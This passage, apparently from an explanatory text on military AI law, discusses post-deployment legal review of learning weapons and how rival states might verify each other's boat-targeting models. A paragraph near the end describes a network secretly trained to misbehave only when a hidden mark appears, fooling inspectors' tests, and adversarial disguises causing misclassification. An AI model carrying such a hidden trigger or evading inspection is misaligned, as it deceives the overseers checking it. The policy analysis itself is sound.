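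The method needs people and equipment that armed forces often lack. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after attacks were slow and under-resourced, and mostly measured whether the attack had achieved its military aim. Weapons could record their own inputs and outputs, which would reduce the work. Even so, Kwik expects a new legal review to take longer than the month in his example, and until then civilians would depend on how commanders respond.

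Iterative assessment is a recommendation. Kwik accepts that a duty to keep reviewing a weapon is hard to find in the wording of Article 36, which ends with the weapon's adoption. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith. This matters because a commander is to blame for ignoring a risk only if a reasonable commander would have known about it. A force that collected no reports would find fewer faults and might also be harder to hold responsible.

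The method suits versioned updates better than online adaptation. For a boat that learns at sea, each report would have to include a copy of the weights in use at the time, so that engineers could test whether the current network has the same fault.

### Could one state check another's model?

If two rival navies agreed that their uncrewed boats would never attack ferries, each would want proof that the other had kept its promise. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with verifying a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but a neural network gives off no signal that reveals what it will do.

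The article describes two proposals from 2026. In one, states would agree to share weights, code, training data and logs, with protections for secrets. In the other, they would monitor the computing power that each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

Sharing weights would at least let inspectors test the model. They could also record its hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing even one weight would change the hash. If inspectors later found the same hash on a boat in port, they would know that the boat was carrying the tested weights at the time, but the crew could load a different file an hour after they left. If the model learned at sea, its hash would change after every update, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated.

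States also have good reasons to refuse. An enemy with the network's weights could search for a disguise that makes it classify a warship as a ferry. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

Inspectors could instead bring their own images and see only the labels, but the owner might have trained the network to misbehave only when a certain mark appears in the image. A test on 299 ferry images without the mark would not reveal this misbehaviour. Help Net Security compares this problem with malware that stays inactive while someone is examining it.

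Monitoring computing power could reveal the training of a very large model but would probably miss a dangerous update. Suppose the original training goes through a million images 100 times and takes 100 chips one day. Retraining on 5,000 images, going through them 10 times, would need 1/2,000 of the computation, so a single chip could finish it in about 72 minutes. An update that only lowered the threshold for reporting a warship would need no training.

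The article goes too far in concluding that verification has to work before any agreement can last, because states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without a system of inspections. But blinding lasers cause recognisable injuries, whereas investigators could not tell from an attack on a ferry alone whether it resulted from secret retraining, an honest mistake or an order. Rival navies could more easily verify limits on the boats themselves, such as their number, weapons and fuel capacity. A boat without enough fuel to reach a ferry route cannot attack ferries there, however its software has been retrained.
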